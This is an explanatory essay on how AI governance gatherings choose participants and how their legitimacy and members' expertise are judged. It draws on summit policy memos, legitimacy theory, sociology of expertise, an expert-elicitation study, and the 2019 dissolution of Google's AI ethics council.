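# Who is invited to AI governance gatherings, and how their expertise and legitimacy are judged

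## How AI governance gatherings choose their guests, and what makes them legitimate

AI governance means setting rules, standards and shared expectations for how people build and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures and regulators do part of this work, and part happens at summits, on expert panels and on advisory boards, which vary widely in size. In September 2026 King Charles III gathered senior figures from the AI industry at Dumfries House in Scotland. Stan (2026), in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*, put their number at about 30, citing a Politico report published before the event and based on unnamed sources. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi seven months earlier, had about 600,000 in-person attendees, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page from the Indian government's National e-Governance Division (NeGD).

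Both gatherings were convenings, meaning meetings or standing bodies whose members a host chooses, to discuss or advise on AI governance. New Delhi stretches the definition, since very few of those 600,000 people can have contributed to the summit's documents. Large summits also have smaller meetings attached to them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, held a closed-door dialogue in New Delhi three months beforehand, and India's technology ministry made it an official pre-summit event. Attendance is therefore a poor guide to how many people decide anything. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the same Oxford group, accordingly use "participation" to mean both who is invited and who can help shape what the participants agree on.

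These gatherings can produce several kinds of outcome. The best known is the declaration, a statement of shared aims that governments sign. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the first summit in the series, the signatories affirmed that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. A gathering can also commission a report, as the early summits did with the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, or advise the government or company that set it up. Companies make voluntary commitments. Asianet Newsable reported that 13 developers of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) announced a joint set at New Delhi. The Dumfries House meeting led to ten published principles, which ABC News covered at their December launch in *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

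None of this has the force of law. The New Delhi declaration, as reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, refers explicitly to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". Voluntary agreements can become firmer later, though. Velasco and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the summits. A document that nobody has to obey matters only if people who did not attend accept it, and one of their first questions is likely to be who attended and who chose them.

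### Ways of choosing

Velasco and colleagues set out four ways for a summit to choose the countries that attend. The early AI summits used host-driven selection, in which the host alone decides whom to invite and need not explain its choices. The host can decide quickly, tailor the agenda to the guests, and pick people who will speak frankly. But participation is narrower, and there is less continuity because the next host may want a very different list. The British government invited 28 participants to Bletchley Park in 2023, while France expected more than 90 countries in Paris in 2025. Outsiders may also suspect favouritism. Velasco and colleagues suggest softening the model with a "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts draw up the list together.

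The Dumfries House meeting is a nearly pure case of host-driven selection. A royal official told Politico that the King's distinctive asset was his ability to bring top-level people together, and that the King would listen and not give his own views. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that participants worked out the ten principles after the meeting, in confidential discussions facilitated by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs policy forums. Such confidentiality plausibly helps rivals speak openly to one another, but it also means that readers of the principles cannot tell which proposals were dropped or who objected to them.

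Curated membership replaces the host's discretion with a fixed group of countries that each meet agreed criteria. The power to exclude therefore passes to whoever writes the criteria and judges who meets them. Members get to know one another and may make firmer commitments, and excluded countries know what they would have to do to join. But a few powerful states can end up dominating, and the criteria are hard to agree on. The memo tentatively lists a threshold of computing power ("FLOP?") as one example, which would be easy to apply but would exclude most of the world.

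In the blended model, a core group has permanent seats, which keeps some continuity, and the host adds guests, who bring some outside views. The host can exclude a guest but not a core member. Velasco and colleagues expect tension between the two groups, which is plausible because the host may not reinvite a guest who speaks too bluntly.

Universal participation opens the meeting to every country. Velasco and colleagues associate it with broad legitimacy, but also with slow decisions, sprawling agendas and watered-down results. Some countries may still struggle to attend. In discussing how often summits should meet, Velasco and colleagues point out that frequent meetings are a barrier for countries with fewer resources. Delegates are probably least candid under this option, since they tend to read out prepared positions when addressing the whole world.

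These four options concern countries, but a panel or board needs named individuals, and hosts have two further ways to find them. In an open call, anyone may apply, and the host or a review body chooses by published criteria. The reviewers can exclude applicants, so they must judge claims to expertise. An open call takes months, while a phone call takes minutes, and it reaches only people who hear about it and have time to fill in the forms. But unlike a private list, it can find people the host had never heard of.

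When governments nominate the members of a panel, each government can veto its own citizens by not putting them forward. The panel may then have members from every continent but nobody whose government finds them awkward. Nominees may also feel that they represent their government, even when the rules require them to speak as individuals, and so speak less candidly. Nomination appeals to hosts because governments find it harder to dismiss a report that their own candidates helped to write. Hosts can also mix the methods, for instance by asking governments for names and then choosing among them, in which case a candidate needs the approval of both the government and the host.

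### The two-track proposal

Velasco and colleagues recommend combining curated membership with the blended model. In Track 1 of the summit, a core group would negotiate the governance of advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones available. Political declarations would focus on this track. Track 2 would cover uses of AI in the public interest and include a wider set of countries, invited by the host or proposed by the core group's steering committee.

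Their suggested criteria for Track 1 are national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over organisations that develop state-of-the-art AI, a concentration of expert talent, and an existing or emerging regulatory framework. They write that, by these criteria, the core could consist of Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

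All sixteen of these took part at Bletchley Park, Britain as host. Thirteen other countries that were there are not on the list, including all three African participants (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and both Latin American ones (Brazil and Chile). The criteria do not obviously require these omissions. Velasco and colleagues join the criteria with "and/or" and set no thresholds, and Brazil, which has an AI bill before its legislature, seems to meet the last one. Somebody used judgement to get from the criteria to the list, and the memo does not explain how.

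Track 1 members would have a good deal of power, because they would choose the hosts of later summits and only they could bid to host. Velasco and colleagues also want hosting to rotate between regions, such as Africa, where feasible, but under the current list no African country could bid. They also recommend reviewing the criteria periodically, which might eventually fix this.

Velasco and colleagues propose places in Track 1 for the leading AI developers. One passage suggests making them full participants, or observers if only countries can be members, while another suggests making them observers from the start. The memo wants them included because they build the systems under discussion, know how those systems work, and would have to carry out much of what the summit agreed. Two of the memo's thirty authors, Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart, have a conflict of interest because they work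 for Google DeepMind, which would be an obvious candidate for one of these places. The memo lists both affiliations and notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation, and the practical case for including developers does not depend on who makes it. Still, the memo makes no comparable offer to civil society organisations, such as rights groups, unions and charities. Velasco and colleagues call civil society's perspectives essential, but the avenue they mention is side events and working groups like those France set up around the Paris summit.

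The argument for a small core is that it gets results, and Velasco and colleagues can point to some. The Bletchley and Seoul summits produced the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI, and then safety commitments from companies in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China. But both summits had the same 28 invited participants, and each held a separate session for a smaller group of leaders. This record supports moderately sized meetings with a smaller session inside them, but it offers little evidence on whether the thirteen countries missing from the proposed core had been hindering progress.

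Okolo and Raji (2026) take the opposite approach in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. The Global Majority means the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, where most people live (some writers say Global South), and Okolo and Raji also include the Pacific island states. In their view, inclusion means helping to originate an agreement, so an invitation to the sidelines, or to sign a text that others have already drafted, does not count. Track 2 looks much like the sidelines they have in mind.

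They also describe a meeting that counts against the claim that large gatherings cannot agree on anything. The Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted in April 2025, had over 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries, and 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed its declaration. However, the declaration was a regional text on shared ambitions and contained no demands on the few companies that build the most capable systems. Helping to draft an agreement also does not guarantee that a country will support it. Five Latin American countries took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, but Okolo and Raji found that none of them had signed it by July 2025.

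### Input, throughput and output

Velasco and colleagues and their critics partly mean different things by legitimacy. Political scientists have terms for this difference, which they developed to study the European Union. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adopts Fritz Scharpf's 1999 distinction between input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy is acceptance based on who took part and whom they represent. Output legitimacy is acceptance based on the quality of the result, which for Scharpf meant how well laws and rules solve the problem at hand. Schmidt links input legitimacy to government by and of the people in Abraham Lincoln's formula for democracy, and output legitimacy to government for the people.

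Scharpf thought input and output legitimacy were both necessary, but he concluded that the EU had to rely on output because Europeans lacked the common identity that strong input legitimacy requires. An AI summit is in an even weaker position because, unlike the EU, it has no elected parliament. Since no electorate chooses the guests, a summit's input legitimacy has to come from weaker sources. Some participants speak for others because a government or a union sent them. Others only resemble the people affected, in sex, region or occupation. The degree to which a body's members resemble those people is its descriptive representation.

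Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which is acceptance that rests on a fair and open procedure. She argues that theorists had said little about what happens between input and output, inside what she calls the "black box" of the political system. She judges throughput legitimacy by efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation with organised groups. For a convening, these would mean things like publishing the criteria for invitations, disclosing who is paying, and recording how the final text came about. Because efficiency is one of the criteria, a consultation that drags on for years can lose throughput legitimacy even if it remains open.

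The small-core argument is mostly about output legitimacy and Okolo and Raji's is mostly about input legitimacy, so evidence of good results does not persuade a critic concerned about authorship. Schmidt denies that there is always a trade-off between input, output and throughput legitimacy. She writes that raising or lowering any of the three affects the other two, for better or worse, and that reforms can strengthen several at once. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) holds that throughput, the quality of procedure, is indispensable but cannot substitute for the other two, so a well-run open call does not make up for a panel's report being wrong.

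### Credible, relevant and legitimate advice

A second scheme, from research on how science reaches policy, applies to gatherings that give expert advice. *Volcano alert level systems* reports that David Cash and colleagues (2003), drawing on more than 30 case studies, found that scientific knowledge needs institutions or procedures that connect experts with decision makers if it is to be usable and influential. Its use then depends on three qualities, which *From regional climate models to usable information* defines. Information is credible if it meets scientific standards of plausibility and technical adequacy, relevant (Cash and colleagues say "salient") if it bears on what its users need to decide, and legitimate if the people producing it were fair and unbiased and considered the values and interests of those concerned. This sense of legitimacy is narrower than the political scientists'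 and closest to Schmidt's throughput legitimacy, with some elements of input legitimacy.

Information has to be credible, legitimate and relevant at the same time, and these qualities tend to come from different people. In a programme that brought satellite data to water managers, *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* traces credibility to the leading scientists involved, legitimacy to the respected regional institutions that hosted the work, and relevance to the users who helped to design the services. A gathering with a fixed number of seats has to trade off these contributions.

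Suppose a health ministry asks a panel whether hospitals should let AI systems read chest X-rays. It appoints eight machine-learning researchers and radiologists, who write a careful report on error rates. Nurses and patients' groups reject the report because nobody consulted them. The ministry then adds eight members: nurses, patients and managers of rural clinics. The new panel is more legitimate, and its work is more relevant because the clinic managers ask what happens when the internet connection fails. But half of its members cannot check the error analysis, so the panel cuts it to one paragraph that everyone can sign, and radiologists elsewhere stop taking the report seriously. The specialists could publish the full analysis as an annex under their own names, but the patients would then be endorsing a recommendation whose main evidence they could not judge.

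## How a claim to AI expertise is judged

A host who wants specialists, as the health ministry did when it chose its first eight members, still has to work out who is one. Some practitioners, meaning people who build, test, deploy or work daily with AI systems, think hosts do this badly. They complain that many of the "AI experts" on conference programmes are executives, heads of policy and non-profit staff who have never trained, tested or deployed a model, while practitioners are left out. They also object that a company's head of policy has a financial stake in what the meeting recommends.

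Researchers have made a related and better documented complaint that governments have too few technical experts. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared rules from the European Union, the United States and China with what technical tools could do at the time. The EU's AI Act, for example, obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but for many kinds of risk no evaluations existed. The Act and a US executive order also required developers to notify the authorities about very large models, but nobody had a way to verify whether someone was training one. Reuel and colleagues conclude that governing institutions need more technical experts to set priorities, turn them into workable rules and check compliance. They belong to the research community they want governments to draw on, but anyone can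 check the gaps they list.

Mittelsteadt (2023), a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, an American think tank, makes the opposite complaint in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*. He argues that officials defer too much to technologists. By his count, only four of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee had non-technical backgrounds. He expects this to create blind spots, because AI affects wages, copyright, schools and hospitals, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

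His main example is a task force that Congress and the Trump administration set up in 2020 to study a shared pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, but the project rested on an economic question, whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI. Mittelsteadt found that the 104-page final report included detailed plans for running the resource but only two paragraphs establishing that there was a problem to solve. He adds that, according to market research, computing costs are mostly not a substantial barrier. Economists could dispute that, but two paragraphs are too little to support either view. He does not call the task force a failure, and he credits the Biden administration with adding an economist and a non-technical policy expert to its staff.

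Both complaints can be true of the same list of names. Mittelsteadt's 22 technical members include Silicon Valley executives, and a practitioner might well say that some of them do not do the work. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Reuel and colleagues want legal, political and social knowledge as well as technical knowledge. Mittelsteadt accepts that most government bodies have too little technical capacity, but he objects to technologists holding nearly all the top posts.

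### Doing the work and discussing it

Much of this dispute is about whether someone can understand a field without working in it. Collins and Evans (2002), both sociologists of science, draw on their own fieldwork in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* to argue that people can, up to a point. A sociologist who studies a group of physicists begins with no expertise in physics. After enough time among them, the sociologist may acquire interactional expertise, which is the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do their work. Visiting sociologists rarely reach contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work itself.

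Under this scheme, a head of policy who has never trained a model may still have a good claim to a seat. But interactional expertise is hard to get. Collins and Evans admit that some sociologists tried and failed to learn enough about certain sciences to analyse them to their own satisfaction. A host could check for it by having the candidate talk to two or three engineers for an hour, then asking the engineers how often they had to correct something basic. A good conference talk is much weaker evidence, because nobody interrupts the speaker.

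Contributory expertise does not require a certificate. Collins and Evans take their best-known example from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on that land, and they had long kept flocks near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. In some respects they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans reject the term "lay expertise" for this knowledge because they consider the farmers experts who lacked certification.

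A content moderator or a nurse who works with an AI tool every day may be in a similar position. They can know when the tool fails and how colleagues work around it without knowing how the model was trained. But time spent with a tool does not by itself make someone an expert. Collins and Evans point out that someone can have huge experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it, because anybody could do it at once. A person who has used a chatbot to draft emails for three years has probably learned little that a newcomer could not pick up in a week.

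Collins and Evans also say that when two groups of experts combine what they know, only one group needs interactional expertise in the other's field, and that group is then responsible for putting the knowledge together. The government scientists could have learned to understand the farmers, but they seemed unwilling. Collins and Evans suggest that the farmers therefore needed a go-between who could speak to the scientists in familiar terms, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself. This is a decent argument for inviting some people who don't build AI, as long as they can talk to both sides.

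Managers' expertise is harder to judge. A scientist on a project to detect gravitational waves complained to one of the two sociologists that, after two years, the project manager still did not understand what the detection work involved. Practitioners say much the same about AI executives. Collins and Evans reply that the leader of a large scientific project need not be able to do every part of it, but should know what such work involves from having done contributory work in a related science. They call this referred expertise. An executive who used to run experiments has it, and one who came from sales or government relations probably does not.

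Technical distinction in one field does not carry over to others. Collins and Evans hold that scientists have nothing special to offer to technical decisions outside their specialism, and should count as ordinary citizens there. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines trespassers as experts in one field who pass judgement in another, where they lack the evidence or the skills. A computer scientist who predicts how AI will affect wages risks trespassing, as does an economist who predicts what models will be able to do in 2030. Ballantyne recognises that many questions span several fields. Most questions in AI governance do, so nobody can answer them without trespassing or getting help. Ballantyne recommends more modesty, and collaboration with people from the other field.

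People can also have a claim to be heard that doesn't depend on expertise. Collins and Evans separate the rights of experts from the rights of stakeholders, who have an interest in the decision whether or not they understand its technical side. The Cumbrian farmers had both kinds of rights. A patient on a hospital panel may have only a stakeholder's rights, in which case testing the patient's technical knowledge would be a mistake. Hosts often mix the two, as the UN's scientific panel on AI does by weighing regional and gender balance along with expertise.

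Collins and Evans acknowledge a gap in their scheme. It sorts people within a field, but they say almost nothing about which fields are relevant, beyond some remarks on why astronomy counts and astrology does not. Arguments in AI governance are often about which fields count. Some people think that forecasting AI catastrophes is a field with experts, and others think it is mostly speculation.

### Choosing between experts without being one

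A host who lacks even interactional expertise has to go by indirect signs. Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice can reasonably choose between two supposed experts who disagree. Goldman counts people as experts, whatever their reputation, if they have a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and the skill to apply them to new questions. The novice cannot check those beliefs directly, but may have five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

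Novices can seldom judge an expert's argument on its merits, because most of its premises are technical. Goldman thinks they can still learn something from watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quickness and polish are less reliable signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. With AI, the debate may never start because the evidence is inside a company. An engineer who says that an unpublished internal test settled the matter may be right, but a rival cannot rebut a test they haven't seen. The host could ask to see the test in advance, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and pay an outside specialist to read it.

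The agreement of other experts is worth less than it seems if they got their opinions from one another. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert endorses it. This expert endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. The odds on the claim rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which means the novice should now be 80% confident. A second endorsement multiplies the odds again, by the ratio

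P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) / P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false).

If the second expert is as good as the first and judges independently, this ratio is also 4, so the odds become 16:1 and confidence rises to about 94%. If the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first one does, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 80%. The same is true if the disciple follows the first expert only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for true and false claims, and adding more such disciples doesn't change the result.

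People in AI often share employers, funders and teachers, and they read the same few reports, so a long list of signatures may represent fairly few independent judgements. The list can still have some value. Goldman gives extra weight to someone who checks a colleague's reasons for flaws before agreeing, because that person could have caught a mistake. A host can therefore ask supporters of a view how they came to hold it.

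Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because institutions certify people who have mastered what the certifiers consider fundamental. Credentials work well in medicine, where a licence covers roughly the work the doctor will do. AI governance has no equivalent credential. A doctorate in computer science from 2005 is weak evidence that its holder understands today's language models, and almost no evidence that they understand competition law. Strictly requiring degrees would also exclude good engineers who left university early.

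Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, a strict rule against such interests would exclude most of the people with inside knowledge of the leading models, including the company representatives at the King's meeting. It seems better to invite some of them, publish their ties, and also invite other people who can follow the technical discussion. Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, which is much harder for an outsider to spot. This warning applies to organisations that raise money to study AI risks as well as to companies that sell AI.

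Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice seems unable to tell whether an expert's past answers were right, but Goldman responds that some technical claims become easy to check later. Hardly anyone in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens.

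A host can check a candidate's 2024 predictions about what AI models would be able to do by 2026. It is much harder to check a claim that a licensing law would prevent a disaster, because if the law passes and no disaster happens, nobody can be sure that the law was the reason. And someone with a good record on the capabilities of models may have no record on the effects of laws. The forum post *Evaluating expertise* suggests looking in such cases at the specific properties that make a person accurate, which it calls a "clear box" approach. Questions about method, or about what would change the candidate's mind, might reveal some of them. But a host needs some expertise to recognise a good answer, so one who knows very little still can't judge the candidate.

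### Where researchers draw the line

Researchers who recruit experts for a study also have to decide who counts as one, and their papers should explain how they decided. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on the development of machine-learning systems and found that 51 gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or a non-expert. They could sometimes infer a definition. In a 2003 paper, for example, the "experts in biology" used to test the system were three graduate students and one undergraduate. But in 29 papers they found no obvious definition.

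When papers stated or implied a basis for calling someone an expert, it was usually a profession (31 papers) or education and certification (30). Work experience was less common (20), and some papers fell into more than one group. Díaz and Smith also recorded what the experts did. Many labelled data or supplied facts, but they helped in only four cases to decide what the system should predict and how people should use it. Someone can evidently be called an expert without having much influence, as at a summit where some guests speak only at side events. The review is limited evidence about AI research in general, because Díaz and Smith searched only the titles of papers, and only in English. Still, one would expect papers that mention experts or expertise in their titles to define the terms more carefully than most.

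Explicit rules for who counts as an expert can be very loose. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) counted anyone with one graduate course in responsible AI, or one peer-reviewed publication, as a "responsible AI expert", and seven of its eight experts were students. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) required at least one peer-reviewed publication on value alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values) or on the design of psychological scales. Two of the seven people who met this test did not rate themselves as experts in either subject. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a forecasting survey, called all 67 participants "experts" for simplicity, while acknowledging that not all of them specialised in the topic. Only 18 were digital minds researchers. Such rules may be good enough for checking the wording of a questionnaire, but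 they would be a poor way to choose government advisers.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and published enough detail to show how it worked. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. From September to November 2025, 272 people took part in rating 24 AI risks, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

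To qualify for Saeri and colleagues' survey, a participant needed either two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at AI research labs, governance or safety organisations, government AI agencies and think tanks, and university posts focused on AI governance or risk. Contributions could be peer-reviewed papers, policy documents or preprints that others had taken up. The researchers applied the rule through screening questions at the start of the survey, so it depended heavily on what people said about themselves.

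Of the 272, 269 met the experience test, 231 met the publication test and 228 met both. Everyone therefore met at least one, with 41 people qualifying only through experience and three only through publications. These figures show what other rules would have done to the same group:

| Rule | People admitted | People lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Either test (the rule in the study) | 272 | 0 |
| Experience required | 269 | 3 |
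| Publications required | 231 | 41 |
| Both required | 228 | 44 |

Requiring experience would have changed almost nothing, while requiring publications would have removed 41 people, or 15% of the group. The published table does not give their regions or employers. Some may well work at companies or government agencies that do not let them publish, so requiring publications would have made the panel more academic if that is the case. The table also leaves out everyone who failed both tests or never heard of the study, and they might have changed the panel more than any of the 44 who passed only one test. A nurse with ten years' experience of medical software would have failed unless she had also written about AI risk.

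The panel was already fairly academic. Of the 227 people who named a type of employer, 102 (45%) worked at universities and 54 (24%) at other research organisations. Twelve worked for governments, nine for companies developing the most advanced AI, and the remaining 50 for other companies and organisations. Of the 269 who gave their sex, 184 (68%) were male, 71 (26%) were female and 14 chose "other".

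Only 211 participants gave a region, and 61 did not. Of the 211, 91 were in North America, 76 in Europe, 17 in Asia, 15 in Oceania, six in the Middle East, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, two in Africa and one elsewhere. Saeri and colleagues say North America and Europe made up 79% of their sample, but the figure is 79% of those who gave a region. Dropping the publication requirement would not obviously have made the sample more regionally balanced, since nearly everyone who had published also had the experience. Recruitment probably mattered more. The team sent invitations from its own database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and put up a public form on which people could nominate themselves.

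Participants then judged their own expertise by choosing which risks they knew enough about to rate. While 163 people claimed expertise on the lack of transparency in AI systems, only 34 did on environmental harm. Yet the panel gave environmental harm, along with four other risks, more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Attributing the environmental estimate to 272 experts would overstate how many people were behind it.

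Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both a risk area and AI development well, and that such people are rare. Many were interested in whether language models could simulate these experts, though some objected that the method was new and unvalidated.

Goldman's tests give further reasons for caution, several of which Saeri and colleagues state themselves. They chose specialists over forecasters with good track records because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. They accept that this may make the probabilities less accurate. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. As for agreement, the final answers are not fully independent because participants saw one another's answers after the first round, although they also saw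 the reasons and could reject them.

Conflicts of interest are less of a worry here, mainly because the paper discloses them. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the bank's employees are co-authors. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on the data, analysis or reporting. The panel named finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, and it is not clear whether a bank would have wanted that result.

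### Three candidates and three agendas

Three hypothetical people want to attend a small meeting on AI. Ana has spent four years training language models at a large developer, which does not let her publish. Ben, the same company's vice-president for policy, is a lawyer who has spoken at a dozen summits. Engineers who work with him say he understands their explanations and asks good questions. Carol has been a hospital nurse for eleven years, and for the last two she has used an AI tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Under the Delphi study's rule, Ana would qualify through experience, Ben probably would too, and Carol would not.

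Suppose the meeting is about how to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. Ana has the best claim to attend, because she does closely related work and would notice if someone proposed a test that could not be run. Her employer would have to pass whatever tests the meeting recommends, so the host should disclose where she works and also invite a tester independent of the company. Ben has enough interactional expertise to follow the discussion, but he would mostly report what his company is prepared to accept. That is useful to know, and the host should introduce him as the company's representative instead of as an independent expert. Carol has no particular reason to attend.

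The order changes if the question is whether the law should make companies report serious AI incidents. Ben drafts and applies rules for a living, so his expertise here is contributory. He also has something like a track record, since the host can compare his predictions about earlier reporting laws with what happened. But his conflict of interest is most serious here, because the law would bind his employer. A former regulator with comparable experience would be a good person to seat opposite him. Ana can explain which failures a company's logs would reveal, but she would be trespassing if she predicted how courts would treat the reports. Carol is more useful than her credentials suggest. Hospitals have long had systems for reporting mistakes, and she has seen colleagues decide not to file a report because the form took forty minutes or they feared blame.

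The third meeting is about whether hospitals should keep using the sepsis tool. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) distinguishes experts from authorities. An expert passes an absolute threshold of knowledge, whereas being an authority depends on who is asking and what they want to know. Carol may not be a national expert on medical AI, but she is an authority for a panel of engineers who want to know what happens when the alarm goes off for the sixth time in a night shift. She has seen only one hospital, so the host should also find nurses from others, preferably ones who haven't already discussed the tool with her. Ana builds language models, and unless the tool is a language model, she may know little about how it works. The panel would do better with a statistician who can check how many cases the tool misses. Ben should attend only if his company makes the tool, to answer questions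 about it, and should leave before the panel decides.

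## Google's ethics council of 2019 and OpenAI's board since 2023

In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), better known as Google's AI ethics council, to advise it on AI. It published no criteria for selecting them, and it dissolved the council nine days after naming them. The council grew out of a dispute in 2018, when thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone images with AI, and Google responded with AI principles that ruled out developing weapons.

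Walker (2019), then Google's head of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider hard cases under those principles, such as facial recognition. The council would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

Five of the eight members were academics, according to the biographies Google (2019) released. Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University studied the economics of privacy, and Luciano Floridi of Oxford was a philosopher specialising in digital ethics. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath had degrees in psychology and AI, and had worked on AI ethics on and off since 1996. De Kai, in Hong Kong, researched machine translation, and Bubacarr Bah, in South Africa, was an applied mathematician.

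The other three ran organisations. William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state, headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Dyan Gibbens, an engineer, was chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company that worked in energy and defence. Kay Coles James, who had served in government under both Presidents Bush, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

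Google said publicly that it chose this mix because it wanted "diverse perspectives". In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) reports that people at the company told her they wanted members who knew things Google did not and who differed widely from one another. Members were also expected to speak bluntly, listen politely, and change their minds when they learned something new. None was meant to represent a particular group. These are sensible criteria for a panel of critics, but hardly anyone outside the company knew about them when Google announced the members.

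### The petition

Some AI experts objected to Gibbens and James almost immediately. On 30 March Acquisti announced on Twitter that he would not serve, saying he did not believe this was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI. He declined to explain further to Kowitt (*Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*, 2019). The petitioners soon cited his withdrawal to support their case, but he never said that James was the reason.

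In their petition, published on 1 April, employees asked Google to remove James and did not mention Gibbens. By 5.30 that afternoon 855 employees and 143 other people had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). The organisers counted more than 1,600 employee signatures by the end of the next day, according to The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation*.

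Google ended the council on 4 April, as Piper (2019) first reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. Accounts of the final number of signatures differ slightly. In a tweet reproduced by Common Dreams (2019), the organisers claimed over 2,300 employees and over 300 outside supporters. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* put the number of employees at nearly 2,500, and James later wrote of more than 2,500 signatures without saying whose they were. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 100,000 employees at the time, so only 2–3% had signed, but that was still a lot of people to sign a public complaint about their employer in four days.

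Google said that the council could not work as it wanted "in the current environment", so it would find other ways of getting outside opinions. In its statement, Google did not mention James or say which of the criticisms it accepted.

### Expertise, views and power

Critics of the council had at least three complaints, often in the same article or even the same sentence. They thought some members lacked expertise, James held offensive views, and the council had no power over what Google did. These complaints call for different remedies.

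Gizmodo reported that some employees were disturbed to find that James had little relevant experience. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, made a broader version of this complaint to MIT Technology Review. He compared the council, which had one philosopher, to an AI law council with only one lawyer. He thought people from other fields could complement the ethicists, but trained ethicists should be at the core.

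Bryson answers that ATEAC was never an ethics board. She says Google wanted a wide spread of knowledge, so not every member needed to know about ethics or machine learning. Her answer is fairly convincing for the work Google had planned. At its first meeting, the council was going to spend a whole day testing a draft policy on face recognition, and a diplomat might well foresee uses by foreign governments that a philosopher would miss. It is less clear what James would have added on that subject, although she knew a great deal about how American government works.

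James's lack of expertise was probably not why most people signed the petition, though. Burns had no background in AI either, and nobody organised a petition against him. The petition against James, which Gizmodo printed in full, describes her views as "anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and does not mention her qualifications.

The petitioners made two arguments about those views. The first was that AI systems already failed to recognise trans people and governments could use them to profile immigrants, so someone hostile to these groups should not help decide how Google handled such problems. The second was that a seat on the council "elevates and endorses her views". As evidence of her views, they cited tweets in which she opposed the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination on the basis of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity.

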